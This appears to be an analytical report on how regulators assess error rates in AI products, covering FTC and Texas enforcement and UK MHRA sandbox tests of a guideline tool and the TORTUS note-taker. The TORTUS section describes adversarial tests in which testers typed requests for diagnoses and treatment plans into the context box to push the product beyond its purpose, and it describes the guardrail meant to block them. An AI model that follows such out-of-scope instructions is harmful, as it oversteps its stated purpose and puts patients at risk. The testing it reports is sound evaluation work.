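The FTC's April 2025 announcement wrongly called 53% the product's "accuracy rate", and an official said the detector "did no better than a coin toss". The 53.2% figure leaves out how the detector treated human writing. If it and the 74.5% figure come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the detector correctly cleared about 96% of the human texts, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would have wrongly flagged about half of them. Even 74.5% is far below the 98.3% Workado claimed, but anyone who relied on the FTC's announcement would underestimate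 the detector.

Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 runs for 20 years and allows the company to make claims about its detectors' effectiveness only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Workado must retain its test data, along with records of how it excluded training data from the tests and why it thinks the test data suit the expected use. Many of the benchmark designers in Bean's review could not have produced these records. Each violation of the order can cost the company up to $53,088.

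The order barely addresses who else may see this evidence. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a requirement to post a statement of the evidence on the product's web pages within a day of making a claim. The final order omits that section, although another section still refers to it by title. Two advocacy groups asked for independent testing, but the FTC declined, saying that the order already required adequate evidence. The Texas agreement does more for buyers on this point, because Pieces must either explain its metrics to them or have an auditor substantiate the metrics.

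Neither settlement sets how much evidence a company needs to support its claims. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standards for AI performance claims are still developing, though companies will probably have to show how they trained and tested the model. An enforcer wanting a clear rule for error rates could start with the 95% upper bound and ask the company to state the rate's unit and define a severe error.

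### Later FTC action

In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders under which Cox Media Group and two other firms will pay $930,000 over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening". The case concerned false claims about what the firms were offering, not a disputed error rate, so it doesn't help show how to test one.

A month earlier, the agency had proposed a much broader view of deception. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that the agency warned companies they risk deceiving consumers if they "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with laws in Colorado and other states. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth, and want the agency to return to protecting consumers. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*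 (2026) likens the plan to the FTC's 1978 attempt to limit television advertising of sugary foods to children, after which Congress cut back the agency's powers.

Hidden steering can deceive people, as when a chatbot always recommends the drug its maker is paid to promote. But in the Workado case the FTC only had to compare an advertised figure with test results. To enforce the proposal, it would have to decide what a model's answer should have been without the steering, and on a contested political subject it has no set of correct answers to check against.

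### Consumer protection law as oversight

The Texas case shows that a state can act against a doubtful error rate without an AI statute and before any patient is known to have been injured. Singer and colleagues suggest that businesses can also use the terms of the agreement to question their suppliers. A hospital could ask any vendor which errors its hallucination rate includes, how many summaries reviewers checked, and how many errors the reviewers missed.

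But Texas applied the law only after Pieces had sold its product and generated millions of summaries. The law also sets no acceptable error rate. If a company truthfully advertised one severe hallucination in every 100 summaries, its claim would not be deceptive, though 5.4 million summaries would contain 54,000 of them. A company that publishes no rate has even less to defend, so strict enforcement could lead vendors to replace their figures with vague praise.

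The FTC can also act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones, so it might be able to act against a dangerous product that its maker describes honestly. One of the advocacy groups asked it to add an unfairness charge in the Workado case, but the agency declined, saying that the deception charge suited the conduct. A hospital that wants a limit on errors can write one into its contract, as Pieces offered in 2023, but the guarantee is of little use unless somebody checks enough summaries to know when the company has broken it.

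## SmartGuideline: assessing hallucination risk in a clinical tool

Texas questioned an error rate after hospitals had started using the product. In the UK, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) has studied hallucinations in products still under development, through a regulatory sandbox called the AI Airlock (a sandbox is a supervised programme in which a regulator and companies test products or rules). According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025), the pilot ran from May 2024 to March 2025. The agency received 40 applications, and four companies completed the pilot. Taking part did not mean that a product was approved.

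One of the four was AutoMedica, which makes SmartGuideline. A doctor types in a question about diagnosis, treatment or doses, and the tool answers from national guidance and cites its sources. Most of the guidance comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidelines for the health service. Some comes from the British National Formulary (BNF), the standard reference on medicines.

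### How the tool finds its sources

A general LLM answers from what it learned in training. SmartGuideline uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages and an LLM then writes an answer from them. AutoMedica's version is proprietary, but Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, describe a common way of doing the search:

1. Software splits each guideline into short sections.
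2. A model turns each section into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that sections on similar subjects get similar numbers.
3. The same model turns the doctor's question into numbers.
4. The software compares the question with every section and picks the closest matches.

The LLM then receives the question and the chosen sections and writes the answer. If SmartGuideline finds nothing relevant, it is supposed to decline.

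Both stages can go wrong. The search might pick a section about adults when the question concerns a child, and the answer would then cite a genuine guideline but give the wrong dose. The search can also miss a section because of how the question is worded. SmartGuideline answered a question about signs that a patient with a venous leg ulcer needs a referral, but gave no answer when asked for the "referral criteria". The LLM might change a number as it rewrites the text, or add something from its training.

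AutoMedica also tested SmartGuideline's consistency by asking it 1,000 questions ten times each, and found that most of the variation was in phrasing. The answers scored 94% and 97% on two measures of similarity in meaning. These scores are reassuring about consistency but are weak evidence of safety, because a small difference in text can be dangerous. "10 mg once a week" and "10 mg once a day" differ by one word, but taking methotrexate, a weekly arthritis drug, every day can be fatal.

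### The two tests

In early 2025, AutoMedica compared SmartGuideline with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops* gives the first results, and the pilot report gives results for a later version.

| Test | System | Questions | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | SmartGuideline | 333 | 0 major | 35 (10.5%) |
| Early version | GPT-4o | 80 | 6 major (7.5%) | 0 |
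| Later version | SmartGuideline | 436 | 0 | 5 (1.1%) |
| Later version | GPT-4o | 436 | 23 (5.3%) | 3 (0.7%) |

A major hallucination is one that could affect a clinical decision. The testers counted an omission only when a system gave no answer or wrongly said it lacked the information. An answer that gave the right dose but left out a warning about kidney disease would not have counted as an omission.

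SmartGuideline produced no major hallucinations in 333 questions, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or 90 in 10,000 questions. It declined 35 of the questions, so it gave only 298 answers, and the upper bound per answer is about 1%.

The samples were very unequal in size. Six errors in 80 answers are compatible with a true error rate of about 3% to 16% for GPT-4o. Even 3% is well above SmartGuideline's bound, so chance probably doesn't explain the difference, although the size of the difference is uncertain. A larger concern is that neither report establishes that both systems got equally hard questions in the early test.

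AutoMedica ran the tests on its own product. The MHRA did not see the test data and could not check whether they were suitable. It considered this acceptable because the pilot was meant to explore regulatory problems, not to approve anything. The doctors taking part did not know which system they were using, which counts in the company's favour.

The two reports also disagree about the number of questions SmartGuideline was asked in the early test. The pilot report gives 413, not 333. The larger figure probably includes GPT-4o's 80 questions, since 333 + 80 = 413. Using it would lower the omission rate to 8.5% and the bound on hallucinations to 0.7%. An agency deciding on approval would need the individual answers to determine which figure is correct.

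The early version of SmartGuideline had only NICE guidelines, although many of the questions were about prescribing and side effects. AutoMedica added drug information from the BNF before the later test. Omissions fell to 1.1%, not significantly different from GPT-4o's rate, and SmartGuideline still produced no hallucinations. With none in 436 questions, the upper bound on its hallucination rate is about 0.7%.

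Of GPT-4o's 23 hallucinations, seven contained factual errors, 12 did not match the source material, and eight cited the wrong guideline, with some answers in more than one group. GPT-4o had no retrieval system, so it was likely to do badly on sources. Counting only factual errors, GPT-4o had seven in 436 (1.6%) and SmartGuideline had none.

GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how SmartGuideline would compare with current ones. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence for retrieval. Their 2026 tests included four clinical tools that search for sources. As a group, these tools made fewer potentially harmful errors than the best general models. They also lost less performance when physicians changed irrelevant details of a case.

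### Can an omission be worse than a hallucination?

The MHRA discussed the early results at a workshop on 28 February 2025 with clinicians, regulators, researchers and AI specialists. Participants disagreed about omissions. Some argued that omissions can do at least as much harm as hallucinations, especially when a doctor does not know something is missing.

In the pilot report, by contrast, SmartGuideline's omissions are said to pose no clinical risk, on the grounds that a doctor has nothing to act on when the system gives no answer. Both systems are then scored using ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, by multiplying a likelihood score by a severity score. SmartGuideline's omissions scored 2 for likelihood and 1 for severity, giving 2, or low risk. GPT-4o's hallucinations scored 3 for each, giving 9, or high risk.

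This scoring understates SmartGuideline's risk. It gives the tool's hallucinations a severity of 1 because none occurred, but severity should describe the harm an error would do if it happened. A wrong dose from SmartGuideline would be just as dangerous as one from GPT-4o. The report combines the highest likelihood with the highest severity, so a severity of 3 would raise SmartGuideline's published score from 2 to 6, which is still better than 9.

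The claim that a refusal carries no risk is also doubtful. A doctor who reads "I cannot answer this" will probably open the guideline, but a busy doctor who reads that the tool has no information on referral may conclude that the guideline sets no criteria. The second message gives false information about the guideline, and its harm depends on whether the doctor checks.

Weighting the two kinds of error makes the trade-off explicit, as penalties for wrong answers do on a factual test. At the early test's rates, 1,000 questions would produce 75 major hallucinations from GPT-4o and 105 omissions from SmartGuideline. SmartGuideline therefore does better only if a major hallucination is more than 1.4 times as bad as an omission (105/75). Most doctors would probably accept that ratio when the omission is an open refusal, but they might not when it is a missing warning in an otherwise good reply.

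Evidence supports the workshop participants who worried about such silent gaps. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of clinical omissions, scored six models separately for harm from what they said and what they left out. All six did worse on omissions. GPT-5.2, for example, averaged 0.09 for harmful statements and 1.13 for harmful omissions. However, an LLM did the main grading, and the results come from test scenarios, not patients.

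A cautious design can itself cause omissions. Ive and colleagues compared two ways of answering 96 questions from the guidelines of a London hospital. In one, they told the model to copy out the smallest safe set of sentences and to include anything critical to safety. In the other, they numbered the lines of the guideline and had the model choose line numbers, after which ordinary software copied those lines into the answer. Three clinicians, all co-authors of the study, judged the results:

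| Result | Smallest safe set | Line numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Major omissions | 16.7% | 0% |
| Minor omissions | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Major additions | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| Minor additions | 12.5% | 22.9% |

The prompt that emphasised safety left out important information in one answer in six. Having the model select existing lines made it impossible for it to invent text, and none of the 96 answers produced this way had a major omission, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. These answers were more than twice as long on average, so a doctor in a hurry may overlook the line that matters. The model can also select the wrong lines, and the clinicians judged four of the 96 answers irrelevant.

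Asking for more complete answers does not always help either. In Wu's tests, a prompt that encouraged completeness improved the general models but made the retrieval tools worse. A maker therefore has to test each change on its own product.

### Grading errors by severity

SmartGuideline's testers took the distinction between major and minor hallucinations from CREOLA, a method and software platform that doctors use to review AI-written medical notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, 2025) describes the method. An error is major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. All other errors are minor.

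The researchers had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations, using 18 set-ups with 25 transcripts each. Two doctors checked every note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
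| Major errors per 100 notes | about 19 | about 64 |

Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to lead to harm. This is true of individual errors, since a hallucination was more than twice as likely as an omission to be major. But there were so many more omissions that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A regulator who looked only at the percentage of each error type that was major would miss this.

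Here too, the hallucination rate depends on whether it is measured per sentence or per note. If each of the 191 hallucinated sentences was in a different note, 42% of the notes contained one. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, reports that published hallucination rates range from 1.47% to 61.6%.

Some changes to the set-up greatly reduced errors, while others increased them. A revised prompt reduced major hallucinations from four to one and major omissions from 24 to ten over 25 notes. When the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, major hallucinations rose to 25 and major omissions to 47. The set-up that performed best on omissions had no major ones in 25 notes, but the true rate could still be as high as about 11% of notes.

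All the researchers worked for Tortus, which makes the note-taker TORTUS, and they tested only GPT-4. They did compare the AI notes with notes written by clinicians, which had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions.

CREOLA grades major errors a second time, combining likelihood with harm. The harm scale has five levels, from a minor injury with quick recovery to the death of several patients. On the likelihood scale, anything below 1% is "very low". An error in 0.9% of notes would get that label, but a hospital that produces 10,000 notes a month would have 90 such errors each month. A risk assessment should therefore give the number as well as the label.

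Doshi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy: Risk-Sensitive Evaluation of Hallucinated Medical Advice*, tries to measure severity without doctors. Software searches each answer for risky language, such as doses, instructions to stop a drug, warnings against a treatment, and advice on whether to seek urgent care. Each phrase has a weight that Doshi set by judgement, and the score is

sum of the weights / (1 + log(1 + length of the answer))

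A 99-token answer (tokens are words or parts of words) containing phrases with weights of 3 and 2 would score 5/5.6, or about 0.9. The division stops long answers from scoring high merely because they are long.

The score does not measure whether the advice is right. Correctly telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance adds points for risk, but leaving out a dangerous drug interaction does not. Doshi presents the score as a way to compare models, and tested it mainly on three small, old ones. A regulator could use a similar score to decide which answers doctors should review first. The error rate among those answers would not be the product's overall error rate, because the software picked them for their risk.

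*CareGuardAI* (2026) goes further and uses a small LLM to grade every answer on a five-level scale adapted from ISO 14971. The grader can also be wrong, so doctors would have to check a random sample of its grades, including those for answers it graded as harmless.

### Assessing the risk of a wrong dose

The MHRA workshop report is not formal policy and does not set out a procedure, but its suggestions include most of the steps for one. A hypothetical guideline tool might give a doctor a daily schedule for methotrexate instead of a weekly one. Staff at one hospital ask the tool 2,000 dosing questions a month.

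1. Fix the intended purpose. The maker declares that the tool gives doctors doses for adults from the BNF. If it answers a question about a child from what the LLM learned in training, that counts as an error even if the dose is right, because nobody has assessed the tool for that use. Workshop participants called this kind of drift "function creep".
2. Choose the unit. Here it is one question about a dose. Counting all questions would dilute the rate with harmless ones about clinic procedures.
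3. Grade the severity. Daily methotrexate is a major error because it changes the treatment, and on CREOLA's harm scale it belongs at the second-highest level, which includes the death of one patient. A misspelled brand name that no one could confuse with another drug is minor.
4. Estimate the frequency, with its bound. Reviewers check 1,500 realistic dose questions and find no major errors. The 95% upper bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%, so the hospital could still see up to four major errors a month. If only five of the questions concerned methotrexate, the test says almost nothing about that drug, and the maker should test high-risk drugs separately.
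5. Estimate how often users notice. The maker plants 100 wrong doses in simulated cases, and doctors miss 30. At the upper bound, about one major error a month would then get past the doctor (4 × 0.3 = 1.2).
6. Count the omissions. The tool wrongly declines 30 of the 1,500 questions, or 2%, which would mean 40 refusals a month. Reviewers also look for answers that leave out a necessary warning, such as the risk of methotrexate in kidney disease, and grade these on the same scale as wrong doses.
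7. Set a threshold before approval and watch it afterwards. Suppose the regulator and the maker agreed before the test on a limit of one major error in 1,000 dose questions. The clean run of 1,500 does not support that limit, which needs about 3,000. The maker can test more questions or remove doses from the tool's purpose.

The fifth step is the easiest to get wrong, because people check more carefully in a test than at the end of a night shift. Another Airlock project, run by the company Newton's Tree, tracked how staff at two hospital sites used AI to read medical images. In Leeds, where most of the readers had over ten years' experience and worked office hours, agreement with the AI stayed about the same. In Glasgow, where all four readers were trainees and some sessions took place at night, agreement rose over time, which may be a sign of automation bias. With only four readers at each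 site, one person could account for much of the difference. Still, a maker that measures detection only with rested specialists will probably overestimate it.

The threshold also needs a companion limit on omissions, so that the maker cannot meet it by having the tool decline most questions.

After approval, the hospital might have a pharmacist review 500 random dose answers a month. If the true rate of major errors were one in 1,000, a monthly sample would contain three or more only about 1.4% of the time, so finding three would be a good reason to investigate. A new version of the underlying model would require a new test.

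British law requires the benefits of a medical device to outweigh its known and foreseeable risks, but it does not set the threshold. The workshop participants suggested setting an acceptable hallucination rate before approval but did not propose a figure. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations of a national commission on AI in healthcare. The MHRA also turned to the period after approval, opening applications for a third phase of the Airlock, on post-market surveillance. The second phase included TORTUS.

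### No-go areas, caution zones and safe zones

Some workshop participants proposed sorting uses of LLMs into three tiers, so that regulators could concentrate on the most dangerous:

| Tier | Uses | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No-go areas | Uses where an error could have severe consequences | No use without human oversight |
| Caution zones | Clinical notes and summaries | Close human supervision |
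| Safe zones | Administration, help with research, patient engagement | The AI may work more independently |

The name "no-go" is misleading, because the participants would have banned only autonomous use. A tool in this tier could still recommend doses if a doctor made each decision. SmartGuideline would probably belong in this tier because its intended purpose includes drug selection and dosing, and its safety would depend partly on how often doctors notice its errors.

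The tiers help regulators decide quickly how much evidence to demand, but they are too broad to replace assessing each particular use. "Patient engagement" could mean an appointment reminder or advice on when to restart a blood thinner after surgery. The advice is more dangerous than many clinical summaries because the patient may act on it without a doctor seeing it. Bean's study of lay people using chatbots is another reason not to assume that conversations with patients are safe.

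A product can also change tier even if its software doesn't change. If a hospital lets nurses act on the guideline tool's doses without asking a doctor, the error rate per question stays the same, but the share of errors that somebody catches may fall. The regulator would then need a new estimate of how often nurses notice errors before it could apply the old threshold.

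## TORTUS: a medical note-taker in tests and in real clinics

TORTUS, like the guideline tool, depends on people noticing its errors. It transcribes a consultation and uses an LLM to write a clinical note or referral letter from the transcript. The doctor has to review the draft before saving it to the patient's record. General practices, hospitals, emergency services and community clinics in the UK use TORTUS, which handled at least 53,681 consultations in one week.

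Its maker, Tortus, joined the second phase of the AI Airlock, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The company describes its tests in the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The agency helped shape the hypotheses and advised on methods, but Tortus ran the tests and analysed the results itself.

Class I is the lowest risk class for medical devices under British law. Tortus certified TORTUS as Class I itself, without a check by an approved body, which assesses riskier devices. The company based this on the product's intended purpose, which is to document consultations, not to diagnose or recommend treatment. Participants in a February 2026 workshop, described in the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, worried that buyers might mistake Class I registration for a "quality stamp".

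An LLM can go beyond that purpose without anyone intending it to. If it adds a diagnosis that nobody mentioned and a doctor later relies on it, the documentation tool has influenced treatment. Tortus wanted to know how often errors like this happen and whether its two safeguards prevent them.

### The two safeguards

Doctors can type extra information into a "context box", such as an examination finding they did not say aloud. The first safeguard in the workflow, the Context Guardrail, checks this text before the LLM receives it. It is meant to block instructions outside the product's purpose, such as a request for a treatment plan.

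The second, called the Shell, checks the finished draft for hallucinations. It compares the draft with the transcript and the typed context and flags anything they do not support. It then deletes or rewrites the flagged text and checks each rewritten passage again before putting it in the note.

### Testing in simulation and in clinics

The simulation had 492 mock consultations, mostly from public research collections, and Tortus's statistical analysis covers 100 of them. The testers added text to the context box for every consultation. In some cases they openly tried to push the product beyond its purpose, such as by requesting the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. They generated each note with both safeguards off, with each one on alone, and with both on.

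In clinics, Tortus used a "shadow run", in which doctors worked with the product as usual while software regenerated their notes in the background under the same four conditions. The shadow run covered 580 consultations for out-of-scope text and 1,745 for hallucinations. To protect patients' privacy, the system did not store the notes or show them to the researchers.

Software split each note into chunks and checked whether the transcript or the typed context supported each one. GPT-5.2 then assessed whether each unsupported chunk could change a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision if it stayed in the signed note. If it could, the chunk was out of scope, and a note counted if it contained at least one such chunk. For example, one mock note stated without support that the patient had never worked with asbestos, which could lead a doctor to miss the correct lung disease.

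| Safeguards on | Out-of-scope chunks, simulated | Out-of-scope chunks, real | Notes affected, simulated | Notes affected, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.2% | 2.9% | 56% | 39% |
| Context Guardrail only | 1.7% | 2.8% | 42% | 30% |
| Shell only | 0.4% | 1.1% | 13% | 17% |
| Both | 0.3% | 1.3% | 10% | 20% |

(The company's summary gives the 1.3%; its detailed results give 1.2%.)

The Shell alone removed about 80% of the out-of-scope chunks in simulation and about 60% in clinics. The mock consultations were easier because actors, medical students and clinicians had performed or written most of them, and infections were heavily over-represented. Real recordings contain background noise, interruptions and several people talking at once.

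Tortus had already put both safeguards into service, so the 39% figure describes what the product would have written without them. The 20% figure is closer to what doctors received, and it refers to drafts they had not yet reviewed. At that rate, the 53,681 consultations would have produced about 10,700 drafts with out-of-scope text in a week.

The label "out of scope" probably also makes much of this text sound worse than it was. In simulation with both safeguards off, 2.1% of chunks were unsupported and 2.2% were out of scope. Only unsupported chunks could be out of scope, so rounding may explain the mismatch, but GPT-5.2 must have flagged nearly all of them as capable of affecting care. In the company's earlier study, doctors graded 44% of hallucinations as major. The 39% figure is therefore closer to the share of notes with any hallucination than to the share in which TORTUS acted as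 a diagnostic tool.

In simulation with both safeguards on, 0.3% of notes contained out-of-scope text that might change a diagnosis, and 1% contained some that might change a prescription. Most of the rest fell under "other", such as a record that the doctor had told the patient to come back if symptoms got worse, when the doctor had not. The company reports that 12% of notes fell in this last group, which cannot be right if only 10% of notes had any out-of-scope text.

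### Why the Context Guardrail made no difference in clinics

The Context Guardrail clearly reduced out-of-scope text in simulation but had no significant effect in clinics. The share of out-of-scope chunks, which is the measure the company tested statistically, hardly changed in clinics. The reported share of notes with out-of-scope text fell from 39% to 30%, but the 30% may be a misprint, since the standard deviation beside it fits a figure of about 40%.

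The guardrail checks only what doctors type, and they typed something in just 87 of the 580 consultations (15%). Even in those 87, it made no measurable difference. Tortus thinks this is because real users rarely try to make the product exceed its purpose. That is plausible, but the researchers could not see what the doctors had typed, so they could not count the attempts.

The simulation tested whether the guardrail stops the instructions it was built to stop, while the test in clinics measured how much it improves ordinary notes. The clinic result doesn't show that the guardrail would fail against a bad instruction, because the guardrail would have no measurable effect if no bad instructions came up. A regulator who saw only the simulation could easily have credited the guardrail with preventing errors in everyday use.

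The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), drawing on its committee of experts, warns that manufacturers who rely on artificial or adversarial tests risk preparing for conditions that rarely occur while missing the variety of real practice. The agency recommends that they list the assumptions about users, data and clinical settings behind their tests, and plan from the start how to check them after sale. One such assumption in testing the Context Guardrail was that every consultation would come with typed text.

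### What a precision of 0.989 means

Tortus also reports precision, the share of a note's chunks that the transcript or typed context supports. Average precision was 0.998 in simulation and 0.989 in clinics with both safeguards on, and 0.979 and 0.970 with both off.

Both of the higher scores look nearly perfect, but they apply to chunks, and a doctor signs a whole note. Suppose each chunk is one statement and errors are independent. The chance that a note with k statements contains at least one unsupported statement is then

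1 − precision^k

| Statements in the note | At 0.998 (simulated) | At 0.989 (real) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 10% |
| 30 | 6% | 28% |
| 60 | 11% | 49% |

A difference of less than one percentage point in precision therefore means almost five times as many 30-statement notes with an error. Errors in real notes are unlikely to be independent, because a poor recording can cause several at once. Fewer notes would then contain an error, but each of those notes would contain more errors on average.

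Precision also misses some errors because the software compares the note with the transcript, not with what people said. If the speech recognition transcribes "fifty milligrams" as "fifteen", a note that repeats "fifteen" counts as fully supported. Workshop participants gave a milder example, in which "pain since CT" becomes "pain since C tea".

Precision also does not count omissions, so a note that left out a penicillin allergy could still score a perfect 1. TORTUS considered studying omissions but dropped them to keep the analysis manageable, even though major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one in its earlier study. This gap matters particularly for the Shell, which deletes text and can raise precision by deleting too much. If it wrongly removed a true statement about an allergy, the score would not fall. TORTUS also calculates recall, which measures how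 much of the relevant information reaches the note, and a regulator should ask for both figures.

Finally, software produced all of these scores, and nobody checked them by reading the real notes. The Shell and the scoring system both look for text that the sources do not support, so they may well miss the same errors. The MHRA concluded from another Airlock project, an NHS England tool that summarises hospital stays, that an LLM's judgement is not enough assurance on its own. Having clinicians read a sample of a few hundred real notes, with patients' consent, would show how far to trust the automatic scores.

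### Whether doctors keep checking

Doctors' review is supposed to catch what the Shell misses. The MHRA warns that this review may become less effective as users come to trust the product. Workshop participants called this a "reliance bias paradox", because the accuracy that makes TORTUS worth using also gives doctors a reason to stop checking it.

As in the accuracy paradox, this could cancel out the benefit of the safeguards, which roughly halved the share of notes with out-of-scope text. If doctors missed twice as large a share of those notes, about as many would end up in patients' records as before.

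The TORTUS study did not measure how carefully doctors reviewed their notes, so this part of the MHRA's findings is based on the judgement of the experts it consulted. Recent experiments show that careless review is a real danger, though their estimates of its size differ.

One of them, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), reports that 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with an LLM's help, and that their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians disagreed with the LLM and its advice was wrong, they resisted it 92% of the time if they thought none of its cited sources supported it, but only 35% of the time if they thought at least one did. When they disagreed and the advice was correct, they accepted it 34% of the time if they saw no supporting source and 77% of the time if they saw at least one. The physicians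 decided for themselves which sources counted as support, so the comparison does not prove that the citations caused the change. Still, a citation that looks right seems to be poor protection against a wrong answer.

Other studies found smaller effects. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which wrong AI suggestions misled pathologists in only 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%. But the AI was wrong in just 120 of those readings, so its errors misled the pathologists about one time in ten. The 0.2% figure describes the overall risk with a very accurate system, while the one-in-ten rate is the one to use when estimating how many of a less accurate system's errors would mislead readers.

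*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another experiment in pathology, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. It did not find the bias more often under time pressure, possibly because there were too few cases to detect a difference, but time pressure seemed to pull people's answers further towards the AI's mistakes.

Experience offers only limited protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong AI suggestions. The wrong suggestions cut very experienced radiologists' share of correct ratings from 82.3% to 45.5%.

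These experiments concern diagnosis, which is a different task from checking a note. A doctor checking a note was in the room and may remember that nobody mentioned asbestos. She may remember less clearly after a full day of appointments, and if the note leaves something out, there is no wrong statement for her to notice. The experiments also do not follow people through months of routine use, so they show that doctors accept wrong advice but not that their checking gets worse over time.

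The MHRA suggests tracking how long users spend on review and how much they edit. Both are easy to record but hard to interpret, since a fall in editing could mean better notes or less careful reading. A maker could distinguish between these explanations by repeating a test with planted errors, the method for estimating detection in the hallucination assessment for SmartGuideline. If doctors caught 80 of 100 planted errors in their first month with the product and 60 a year later, their review would have become less reliable, even if the notes had improved.

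TORTUS already flags some notes that score poorly on its automatic measures, but it sends them to an administrator for later review. The doctor signing the note does not see the flag. Seeing it might direct her attention to the drafts that most need it, but she might then check the unflagged ones even less.

### Clinicians make mistakes too

One fair objection is that doctors' own notes contain errors. Some members of the MHRA's expert committee wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they could not guarantee more than 99% accuracy in their own transcription. If a hospital rejects a note-taker for errors its doctors make just as often, doctors lose the time it would have saved them, with no benefit to patients.

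By the same arithmetic, 99% accuracy per statement would leave an error in 26% of 30-statement notes, close to the 28% for TORTUS. But the 99% came up in a discussion and nobody measured it, so it doesn't show that the two are equally good. The company's earlier study offers some evidence. Clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the AI's but fewer omissions.

The comparison should also be between finished notes. TORTUS's precision score describes drafts, and how much a draft improves depends on how carefully the doctor checks it. A hospital could record a sample of consultations, randomly assign each to TORTUS or ordinary note-taking, and have independent clinicians compare the signed notes with the recordings. They would need to count omissions as well as hallucinations, and grade both by severity. The expert committee preferred combining frequency with severity to relying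 on a single precision score, though clinicians pointed out that an error's severity often becomes clear only later.

Even if an AI note-taker and doctors made errors at the same rate, the risks would differ. Doctors make different mistakes from one another, while a fault in one product can repeat the same mistake in thousands of notes before anyone notices. But a company can correct that fault everywhere with one update, while a hospital has no equivalent way to correct its doctors' mistakes.

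### Note-takers outside medical device law

In July 2026, the MHRA settled part of the question that Tortus had brought to the Airlock. Under its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a product intended only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. Nor is one that drafts letters or suggests codes for conditions the speakers explicitly named. A product becomes a device if its maker adds suggested diagnoses or merely advertises that it "guides diagnosis". The guidance does not classify named products, but its examples of products that are not devices closely resemble TORTUS's stated purpose.

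Tortus had argued that intended purpose alone may be a poor basis for classifying such products, because hallucinations can make them behave like products in a higher class. The MHRA did not accept that an unintended output creates a new purpose. It does expect makers to design products that behave consistently with their stated purpose, and to reduce known hazards such as hallucination through design before relying on warnings. But the legal duty to monitor medical devices after sale does not apply to products that are not medical devices.

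The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) expressed concern, pointing out that earlier NHS guidance required suppliers to have Class I registration to join the NHS list of note-takers. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates objected to leaving clinicians to judge the accuracy of products they are not trained to assess.

The MHRA's position is defensible. A faithful summary contains no medical judgement of its own, and Class I registration never involved an outside check of TORTUS's accuracy, so removing it takes away less protection than one might expect from the label. But the exemption is based on the assumption that a clinician will review the output, and a month earlier the MHRA had cautioned against treating human oversight as a "fixed" safety control.

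Much of the responsibility now falls on hospitals. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter from the health service and the MHRA to hospital chief executives, tells hospitals to consider automation bias, train staff, and secure contractual rights to monitor performance and audit suppliers. It also asks them to check whether new features have turned a product into a medical device. Hospitals may struggle to do this well. HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026) reports that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has begun an inquiry into these tools. HSSIB found that their use is growing faster than knowledge of their safety, and that systems for reporting AI incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks.

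### The National Commission's recommendations

The MHRA had set up an independent National Commission in September 2025 to advise on how Britain should regulate AI in healthcare. The Commission took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), it found broad public support for AI in healthcare, provided the AI is safe, people oversee it, and patients know when it is in use.

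Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which it compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller permission once the model had proved safe in practice. Utah has tried staged permission for an AI system that renews prescriptions. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the early stages would take place with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI.

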